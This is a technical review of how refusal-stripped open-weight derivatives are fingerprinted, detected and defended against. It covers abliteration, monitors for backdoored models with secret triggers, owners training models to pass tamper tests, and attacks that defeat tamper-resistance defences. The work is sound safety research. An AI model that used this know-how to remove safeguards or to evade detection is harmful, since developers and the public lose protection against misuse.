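GhostSpec compares two models without running any inputs through them. An attention block uses query and key matrices to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and value and output matrices to determine what to copy from them. GhostSpec multiplies the two matrices in each pair and takes the singular values of the products. Two models can store different matrices and still compute the same thing, as in the rotated model from the first section, and comparing the products removes much of this ambiguity. GhostSpec then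 keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and measures the average squared difference between the two models' values in each layer.

On this score, a version of Llama 2 with different weights but the same behaviour gets 0.976, as does Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning Llama 2. Llemma gets 0.953. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B gets 0.000, though another unrelated model gets 0.50. Over 55 pairs of models, the two versions of GhostSpec reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false matches. These F1 scores are best-case figures, because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same pairs.

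These results imply that much of a model's internal structure survives in its derivatives. Hundreds of billions of tokens of further training left the overall geometry of Llama 2's activations nearly intact. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on Llama 2's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then applied them to other models without retraining. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on related fine-tuned models and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated ones. Some general information therefore seems to survive in its original form.

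But identifying a model's ancestry does little to show whether its refusals have been removed. These tests class Llama 2's base model and its chat version as close relatives, although only the chat version had safety training. Since adding refusals barely affects the results, there is no reason to expect the tests to detect their removal.

For GhostSpec and exact abliteration, this follows from the algebra. The edit leaves the query and key matrices alone, so their product is unchanged. It turns the value–output product *M* into (*I* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ)*M*. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the old singular values and σ′₁ ≥ σ′₂ ≥ … the new ones, then

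σᵢ₊₁ ≤ σ′ᵢ ≤ σᵢ

Each singular value can fall at most to the next value on the original list. Most neighbouring values in a large matrix are close together, so half of the fingerprint will usually change very little. The other half stays exactly the same, however much the model's refusals change.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use refusal directions to test a model's lineage. They average a model's refusal directions over its middle layers and compare the result between models by cosine similarity. In their main test, they assigned all 76 derivatives to the right family. Similarity to the parent was at least 0.97 after quantisation, 0.68 to 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging. It fell to about 0.5 in two models whose safety training had been broken, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated models.

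Xu and Sheng interpret the remaining similarity of 0.5 as a detectable trace of the original safety behaviour, but the comparison with unrelated models is weak support for this. Independently trained models don't share a coordinate system, so their directions should be nearly perpendicular whether or not both models refuse. A derivative inherits its parent's coordinates along with its weights, and base models already separate harmful from harmless requests to some extent, so the 0.5 could come from ancestry alone. Nor is a similarity this low specific to tampering, since a pruned relative of Llama-3.1-8B (a copy with many of its weights deleted) had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other members of the family.

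Merges need a different kind of lineage test because they have several parents. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately. Bin Adil and Aamir recover the proportions from a sample of the weights. If *y* is the merge, *x*₀ the model that all the parents came from and *x*ᵢ the parents, they fit

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)

by least squares. Subtracting *x*₀ matters because the parents are nearly identical as they stand, while the changes that separate training runs made to them usually point in quite different directions. In one merge with a published recipe, the fitted proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones.

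Even someone who knew the exact recipe couldn't tell from it whether the model refuses. Averaging an aligned model with its abliterated version turns each edited matrix *W* into (*I* − ½*r̂r̂*ᵀ)*W*, which writes half as much along the refusal direction as before. Depending on where the threshold for refusal lies, that may be enough for many refusals or for almost none. Conversely, a model can learn another model's behaviour from its outputs, through distillation, without inheriting any of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no weight test can detect this.

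### Testing for removed refusals

Tests for tampering use the difference between two related models, which lineage tests are designed to ignore. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examine how fine-tuning changed the attention and feed-forward output matrices. They take the top 20 singular directions of each matrix's change, or 40 per layer, on the theory that the largest changes correspond to the behaviours that fine-tuning added. They then run the model on ordinary inputs and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. An input triggers an alarm if its similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

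The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more inputs. If the *n*th input is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the chance that it sets a new maximum or minimum for one direction is 2/*n*, so the chance for *t* directions is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so by this bound it could take 256,000 inputs to reduce the false alarm rate to 1%. The real number would be smaller if several directions trigger the alarm on the same inputs.

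The main tests of the monitor used models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. False alarms stayed below 1%. For models trained to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of the answers about that subject. The method flags individual inputs, so it doesn't show whether a whole model has lost its refusals, and it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

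Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, turned the same idea into a test of a whole checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. The weight signal is the share of the delta that lies along its top singular direction:

*E*₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

averaged over the output matrices in the middle layers. Exact abliteration gives a rank-one delta and therefore a value of 1. The activation signal, ρ, resembles a measure that Kabir and Tiganj used: the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations along the original's refusal direction, here at the last token, as a fraction of the same gap in the original. It is near 1 in an intact model and near 0 after abliteration. Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them, with ρ counted negatively.

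The test set had 57 public models that had lost their refusals and 37 ordinary fine-tunes and merges. Hurtado set each threshold with one model family left out, then applied it to that family to estimate how well the tests would work on new kinds of model.

| Test | AUROC | Detected in unseen families | False alarms in unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation signal | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight signal | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
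| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Messenger's comparison with the original | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |

With a threshold set on the whole collection, the combined test missed 4 of the 57 models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37. Combining the signals helps because they fail on different models. The activation signal follows a single direction, so it can miss edits that remove refusal along several. It also does badly on reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse during the chain of thought, after the point where the signal is measured. The weight signal catches many of the edits that the activation signal misses, but it responds to anything that changes a model mostly along one direction.

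An 11% false alarm rate is high for a platform that hosts mostly ordinary models. If 5% of the models it checked had lost their refusals, about 70% of the flags would be wrong. Hurtado therefore recommends using the test to decide which models a person should review. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%.

It could also be higher in practice because of the models Hurtado left out. Hurtado excluded another 14 checkpoints that had gone through the whole procedure but still refused. A weight signal is likely to mislead when an edit meant to remove refusals has failed. In a separate experiment, Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. The model still refused and ρ was 0.99, but *E*₁ was 1.0. Training that strengthened a model's refusals also gave an *E*₁ of 1.0, and none of the 37 ordinary models had strengthened refusals.

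Both signals require a trustworthy copy of the original model. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does limited harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the base model instead of the correct chat model, *E*₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the test still flagged the abliterated model. If the supposed original isn't genuine, however, the comparison is worthless. Hurtado therefore wants the reference to come from the publisher, with a cryptographic signature, and never from whoever uploaded the derivative. The test also fails if an owner who knows how it works trains a model to pass it, as Hurtado demonstrated on one small model.

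Messenger tried to detect modified models without comparing them to the originals, by measuring only how well a model's activations separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Each of 14 models was classified using thresholds set on the other 13, and 10 were classified correctly. The estimates are noisy because each rests on only 16 pairs of prompts, and most of the confidence intervals cross the threshold for passing. Two base models scored below 0.7, which Messenger explains by saying they never learned to represent harmful and harmless content differently. However, Lee and colleagues found that activations in their base models separated the two with an AUROC above 0.9. Messenger's prompts were more closely matched, and a low score along the difference-of-means direction doesn't rule out good separation along another direction.

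One of Messenger's models stopped refusing after fine-tuning, but its internal structure looked normal. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, its refusal direction was intact, and scanning other layers didn't expose it either. Messenger suggests that the training changed only the last stages of the model, but didn't verify this. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models would probably also be hard to detect with Hurtado's activation signal, which looks for lost structure, because they too kept much of the gap along the original refusal direction.

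Such derivatives are still easy to detect by asking them harmful questions. Messenger's check with 20 harmful prompts took two or three minutes per model, and the internal scan took 10 to 40 seconds. Internal tests are more useful when a maker has trained a model to refuse the standard test questions but answer others. None of the collections that Messenger and Hurtado tested was designed to include such a model.

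## Can interpretability results be reused on a derivative?

Someone who knows which model a derivative came from may want to reuse existing interpretability results from that parent model. Training a good dictionary of features can take hundreds of millions of tokens, so repeating it for each of several thousand derivatives is impractical.

Feature dictionaries (SAEs), probes and steering vectors differ in whether they can be reused on a derivative. A steering vector is any vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, researchers add the refusal direction to make a model refuse.

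Some cases can be settled just by checking which layers changed. The activations at a layer depend only on the text and the weights up to that layer. If a derivative's first changed matrix is in layer 20, every SAE and probe for layers 1 to 19 gives exactly the same output as before on the same text. A steering vector added at layer 10 could still have a different effect, because that effect depends on all the later layers. If all the changes come before the point where the vector is added, the later layers still compute the same function of their input, but the input itself may differ. Most of the targeted edits among the 23 Gemma derivatives covered only some layers, so it is worth first checking which ones changed.

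### Feature dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues tested the transfer of SAEs in 2024, using the middle layers of three small base models and their chat versions. On Mistral-7B's chat model, the base model's SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the activations, compared with 69.2% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. They also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text:

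loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ₛ its loss with the reconstruction, and *L*₀ its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. The base model's SAE scores (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%, almost the same as the 99.01% for the chat model's own SAE. Both percentages overstate how good the SAEs are, because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that most reconstructions score well by comparison. The increase in loss is easier to interpret, and it is 0.10 with the base model's SAE and 0.08 with the chat model's.

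The SAE trained on the Gemma v1 2B base model failed to transfer to the chat version. It recovered only 25% of the loss, and the squared error of its reconstructions was about 16 times the variance of the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large difference between the two models' weights. A large difference in weights is therefore a reason to expect poor transfer, though a small one doesn't guarantee success.

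All these figures leave out the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the variance explained by the base SAE on Mistral's chat model fell to 32.2%. Training that SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model raised it to 65.4%, so adapting an SAE can take far fewer tokens than the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. Nearly half of the excluded tokens in the chat model were line breaks. The last token of Llama-3.1's chat template is also a line break, so in some models the same exclusion could remove the position where researchers measure refusal.

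*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text. A comparison that runs the aligned model on one kind of text and the derivative on another would wrongly attribute this increase to the derivative.

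Transfer also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base version worked nearly as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

Pruning, which also edits weights directly, seems to be the closest tested analogue to abliteration. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half their weights deleted. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model, 2.4% after pruning with a method that takes account of each weight's inputs, and 7.7% after pruning with one that deletes the smallest weights. In the last case, the average number of active features also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Since the SAE still reconstructed over 92% of the variance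 with fewer than half as many active features, the reconstruction score may not show whether the features themselves survived.

### Good reconstruction with different features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations perfectly with almost unrelated features. The proof considers activations that all lie along one direction *v*. Take a direction *u* perpendicular to *v*, and let an SAE have the features

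cos θ *v* + sin θ *u* and cos θ *v* − sin θ *u*

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a direction *v* with two features, each at an angle θ to *v*, that have opposite components along a perpendicular direction *u*. When both features are equally active, their components along *u* cancel and only a multiple of *v* remains. Another SAE can do the same with a direction *u*′ perpendicular to both *u* and *v*. Any feature from one SAE then has a cosine similarity of cos² θ with any feature from the other, which is only 0.03 when θ is 80°. Real activations vary in many directions, but if one direction accounts for most of the variance, a good reconstruction score may mostly reflect how well the SAE reconstructs that direction.

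Galichin and colleagues compared the features active in the base and chat models on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAEs still described the chat activations fairly well on these tokens, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each activation uses 100 features, so the models shared between about 18 and 67. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that chat training changes when existing features are active and does not need to create new ones. Some turnover was inevitable because they picked the tokens whose activations moved most. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of it is due to training. The base model's SAE also can't reveal a new feature, which would end up in the reconstruction error.

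Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports an even larger contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on any of four tasks, the activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original ones, while the similarity of the SAE's feature activities fell as low as 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). After training on refusals, the similarities in the deepest layer tested were 0.980 for activations and 0.707 for feature activities.

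Chopra concludes that the stable activations conceal substantial change, but a simpler explanation may account for much of this result. Suppose a component shared by all activations makes up 95% of each activation's squared length. If the remaining parts have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 before and after training, the total similarity is still 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. Raw cosine similarity would then be insensitive to change, as CKA can be, and the SAE would be detecting ordinary movement in the remaining 5%.

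Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts more features in an early layer than in a late one (30 against 10). These totals represent three flagged directions of change against one, because the method lists ten features for each direction it flags as unusual. The feature activities themselves changed more in the late layer, as they did for the other tasks, so the totals aren't a good reason to expect an early-layer dictionary to fail first on a derivative.

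### When features keep their effect

A dictionary can be useful without reconstructing everything, provided the features of interest still affect behaviour. Galichin and colleagues tested this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 features of the base model's SAE whose activity in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length.

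Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations still cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the 64 features were instead chosen by their activity in the base model, the approximation hardly worked, and only five of the features were the same. So the old dictionary contained features that can control refusal, but the base model's activity didn't identify them. The two approximations also differ in their similarity to the refusal direction (0.51 against 0.34), which might explain part of the result. A useful control would be to combine random features to reach the same similarity.

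In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data to study later fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad examples from a narrow area, such as incorrect car maintenance advice, which made it recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, tried steering with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding one of these, which they call a toxic persona feature, made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

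This is good evidence that an SAE trained before fine-tuning can still identify causes of a later change. For a model that has lost its refusals, though, the search would also have to rank features by how much their activity fell. The causal test would then run in reverse, adding the features to the derivative and subtracting them from the aligned model.

### Probes

Probes transfer well in the best direct test so far. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. It then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest's matched safe and unsafe prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

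In the distilled models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If only the rotation had mattered, the probes would have kept between 0.82 and 0.86 of the separation, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. Directions for 38 unrelated distinctions had rotated by similar amounts. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy, so the angle between directions is a poor reason to discard a probe.

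Tsatsos left out models trained only by reward because they had barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between their activations and the base model's. This matches Kabir and Tiganj's finding that reward training changes activations relatively little. It suggests that probes may carry over well to reward-trained derivatives, but this is a guess, because the models Tsatsos examined had not been trained to comply with harmful requests.

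A transferred probe also keeps the faults of the original. These probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't. They beat a classifier that used only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the other prompts.

Tsatsos fed in the prompts without a chat template and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. The test therefore did not cover the template's last token, where harmfulness probes lost much of their separation in the 138-model study.

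The same difference between positions appears in a task unrelated to safety. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' *d*′ by 0.34 on average. In two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations at positions after the text transferred the change in the answers, but copying those at the text's positions did not. In one of the two models, the text's activations contributed in earlier layers.

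Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements about negated statements. Probes already separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, and post-training improved the answers of several models that had not been using this information. A model's answers can therefore get better or worse while a probe's results on the text hardly change, so someone who tests a frozen probe only on the request's tokens could miss both kinds of change.

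### Steering vectors

Steering vectors transfer much less predictably. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze each model's weights and trained a vector for every layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the vectors between related models and measured the recipient's gain as a fraction of its gain from its own vectors. A score of 1 means the transferred vectors worked as well as the recipient's own, and a negative score means they made the model worse at mathematics.

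| Transfer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to mathematics model | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics model to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat to mathematics model | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics model to chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The median of the 14 scores is 0.34. In all three families, transfer worked better from a base model to its chat version than the reverse, so a good result in one direction doesn't imply a good result in the other. The scores are hard to compare between recipients because they also depend on how much each recipient gains from its own vectors. The tests didn't include refusal vectors or safety-removed models, so the range of scores is more informative here than any single figure.

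There is a structural reason for probes to transfer better. A probe needs only one reliable cue to survive in the activations, whereas a steering vector needs the later layers to respond to what it adds, and these may be different directions even within one model. For two normally distributed classes with the same within-class covariance Σ, the best linear probe is

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages. Suppose the averages differ by 2 units in one component and 1 unit in another, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 and no correlation between the components. Then *w* is proportional to (2/16, 1/0.25), or (0.125, 4), so the probe almost ignores the component in which the classes differ more. If later layers respond mainly to that component, adding *w* to the activations will have little effect, however well it works as a probe.

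In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between the best probe and the difference of means in three chat models. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The difference of means was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes.

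They then transferred both kinds of direction between the models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the recipient's own probes, and the transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the recipient's own vectors. The steering vectors did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

This comparison favours probes somewhat, since AUROC changes little when classes are far apart. On the *d*′ scale, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and steering did worse in only nine of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The models also come from different families, and the maps may have caused some of the loss in steering. A derivative usually shares its parent's coordinates and needs no map, so these percentages don't predict how well its parent's vectors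 will work on it.

A steering vector translated from one model to another can work about as well as one computed in the recipient. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports this result for a vector related to refusal, translated between two sizes of Gemma 2.

### What should fail first after abliteration?

For exact abliteration, algebra predicts some of the failures. An SAE computes a feature's activity from *e*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation, *e* the feature's input direction and *b* a constant. Deleting the refusal direction *r̂* from *x* changes this by

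−(*r̂*·*x*)(*e*·*r̂*)

The change is largest when a feature's input direction overlaps *r̂* and the text's activations had a large component along *r̂*. Suppose that *r̂*·*x* is 10 for a harmful request and *e*·*r̂* is 0.5. The feature's input falls by 5, so a feature that had been 3 above its threshold becomes inactive. If *e*·*r̂* is −0.5, the input rises by 5, and the feature may become active even though the request is unrelated to what it represents. On a harmless request where *r̂*·*x* is 1, the input falls or rises by only 0.5.

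Kazei provides some evidence about which features these might be, using an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and applied to the chat version. The features most closely associated with the refusal direction concern style: hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the usual opening of a refusal, first-person speech, and apology. If this holds more widely, abliteration should disturb features for a cautious or polite manner before features for weapons or crime. That would fit Fafuła's finding that abliterated models used fewer words of doubt. But Kazei ranked the features by correlation, and the refusals were responses to factual questions the model couldn't answer.

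An SAE could lose everything along *r̂* with almost no effect on its reconstruction score, because one direction out of thousands usually holds very little of the variance. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions into the abliterated model could also restore a component along *r̂*. The model's own activations have none, but the SAE's features and constant term may. Later matrices can no longer write along *r̂*, but they don't erase what is already there, so a test that replaces activations with their reconstructions could accidentally bring back some refusals.

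Whether a probe still works after the edit depends on its direction. A probe along *r̂* gives every input the same score. A probe along the harmfulness direction, which in Llama 2 is nearly perpendicular to *r̂*, keeps nearly all of the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless inputs. Its threshold may still need adjusting, because deleting any component along *r̂* that the two classes share can shift all the scores.

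In steering tests on a derivative, adding *r̂* should still cause refusals if the later layers respond to it as before, but removing it does nothing because it has already been removed. Any other steering vector with a component along *r̂* would reintroduce that component and might cause refusals as a side effect.

These predictions cover only the direct effect of the deletion, and many public derivatives don't follow the exact formula.

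No published work appears to test an SAE on an abliterated model. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, for instance, compares 12 public derivatives by their weights, KL divergence, scores on 13 ordinary tasks and answers to 400 harmful requests. Those measurements don't show whether an SAE trained on the original model still works on a derivative. Google has published SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family, so researchers could test this on Gemma 3 derivatives without training their own.

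### Checking a result before reusing it

The check should begin by identifying the derivative's exact parent, not just a family such as Llama, because an SAE or probe is trained for one layer of one model version. Comparing the derivative's weights with the publisher's copy of the supposed parent shows whether the parent is correctly labeled and which layer changed first. Before that layer, SAEs and probes need no further testing on identical text. From that layer on, tests should run both models at the same numerical precision and on exactly the same tokens, including those of the chat template.

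The next check is whether the SAE reconstructs the derivative's activations as well as the parent's. Running it on the same text in both models shows how much unexplained variance and loss increase, and how many features are active. These measurements should be separate for the request, the template and the answer, and should include tokens with extreme activations. The same comparison with a harmless fine-tune of the parent gives a baseline for ordinary change. If the result to be reused concerns refusal, the error along the refusal direction matters more than the total error.

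Frozen probes then need testing at each token position where they will be used. These tests need the same controls as the studies above: a probe for something unrelated to harm, a text-only classifier and, if the frozen probe fails, a refitted probe.

Even a probe that still ranks requests correctly may need a new threshold, as many did after benign and harmful fine-tuning. Setting one accurately takes a lot of data. If three of 300 harmless requests exceed the new threshold, the observed false alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The final test also needs requests that weren't used to set the threshold.

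Someone with enough labelled requests could train a new probe on the derivative. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, recommends this in most cases, and recommends transferring the old probe only when the original labelled texts are no longer available. A new probe is a better monitor than a transferred one, but it can't show that the derivative has kept the parent's representation unchanged.

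Researchers need a new causal test to claim that the derivative uses the same mechanism as its parent. Wang and colleagues' two-way steering is a good template, with a random direction as a control and the steering strengths set so that the control disturbs unrelated text as much as the tested direction does. For refusal, the researcher would add the feature or direction to the derivative and check whether it refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones.

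The same change in behaviour can also happen in different ways. Sinii and colleagues found that the vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, produced about 75% of the improvement. The equivalent check for refusal is to start the derivative's answer with "I'm sorry" and measure how much of the steering effect this reproduces.

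## What does this mean for tamper resistance?

Abliteration and training by reward can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its general abilities in place. This suggests that a safeguard consisting only of refusals protects little once the weights are public. The argument has four steps:

1. The aligned model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm.
2. People can remove its refusals.
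3. The derivative keeps the knowledge and skills.
4. A derivative that complies with harmful requests therefore gives competent help.

The evidence is strongest for step 2. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them further training. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and counted only derivatives that lost at most a tenth of their original score on a general knowledge test. Under the most effective kind of tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five with built-in defences. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to strip of refusals.

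Step 3 holds for some derivatives but not all. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting knowledge loss and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks very dangerous on a compliance test but has lost much of what would make its help useful. The same is true of Kabir and Tiganj's imitation-trained Llama model.

Step 4 is weaker still. In one experiment that Young reviews, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated code-writing models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but model size limited how often they succeeded. Removing refusals evidently gives access to a model's existing ability but adds little to it. A detailed and persuasive answer can also be wrong, so even Hossain and colleagues' scores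 don't directly measure competent help.

A lot therefore depends on step 1. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) argues that models already acquire substantial harmful knowledge in their initial training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 64.6% of a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, where guessing gives 25%. The set excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But the questions cover related expert knowledge, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon.

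### Refusals that survive an edit

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, so a model's activations just before it answers differ sharply depending on whether it is about to refuse. Abliteration relies on that difference. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to give longer refusals that start with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline explicitly and give a brief ethical reason. After abliteration, three models trained this way had refusal scores of 90.9 to 96.7, down from 100. According to Young, the ordinary versions' scores fell by 70% to 80%. Abliteration also lowered the Llama-2 model's general knowledge score from 46.4 to 41.8.

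These results don't show that the training spread refusal through the network. If refusals and ordinary answers both open with an overview, the activations before the first word are likely to differ less, and comparing them in the usual way may find a weak or irrelevant direction. A single direction might still control refusal a few sentences into the response.

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) deletes the refusal direction from a model's activations during safety training, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. Young reports that this cut the success rate of such deletions on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Hossain and colleagues included a ReFAT model among the 21 they tested, and it too scored above 0.74 after tampering. None of their nine kinds of tampering was abliteration, so ReFAT may still work against abliteration as intended. But further training can change the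 new way of refusing as easily as the old one.

A more resistant model does not necessarily represent refusal in a more complex way. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training moved a seven-billion-parameter model's refusal representation to an earlier layer, where it still had few dimensions.

Other defences are meant to hide the refusal direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that random substitutes replace the activations that cause refusals. A matching correction to the matrices that read from the stream preserves the model's normal behaviour. After abliteration, the defended models had higher refusal scores than the undefended ones, by 2.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points for Gemma-2-9B. However, the defended Gemma model gave harmful answers about as often as the undefended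 one, so most of its extra refusals apparently replaced answers that weren't harmful.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses false directions to mislead the search. According to Young's summary, it cut the success rate of one automated edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. The paper presents the method as a defence for models that have already been trained, and notes that most earlier defences need a separate training run for every checkpoint.

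Hiding the refusal direction helps only against people who look for one. Young notes that such defences may lose value as tools stop relying on an estimated direction. Developers also have to choose a defence before release, while others can try new methods on the same weights for years afterwards.

### Weights that resist retraining

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the aim is to find weights from which harmful training makes little progress. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates such training on the current model and measures how unsafe the result is. It then adjusts the weights from before the simulation so that the next simulated attack will do less damage. In symbols, it minimises

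λ₁ · average of *L*safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *L*keep(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after simulated harmful training, and the average is over different simulated attacks. *L*safe is high when the attacked model is unsafe. *L*keep is high when the defended model predicts ordinary text badly or its activations on that text have moved.

The choice of *L*safe was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on dangerous text after the attack, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps of retraining, but the error then fell again. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, which spread probability over many tokens, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any stage.

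The method was tested on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy (%) on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, before and after fine-tuning. RMU is an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
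| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

RMU's results show how misleading it can be to test a model without tampering with it. The model seemed to have lost its knowledge, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning brought back most of it. The model may have learned some of this anew, but with so few steps, it seems more likely that fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the model still had.

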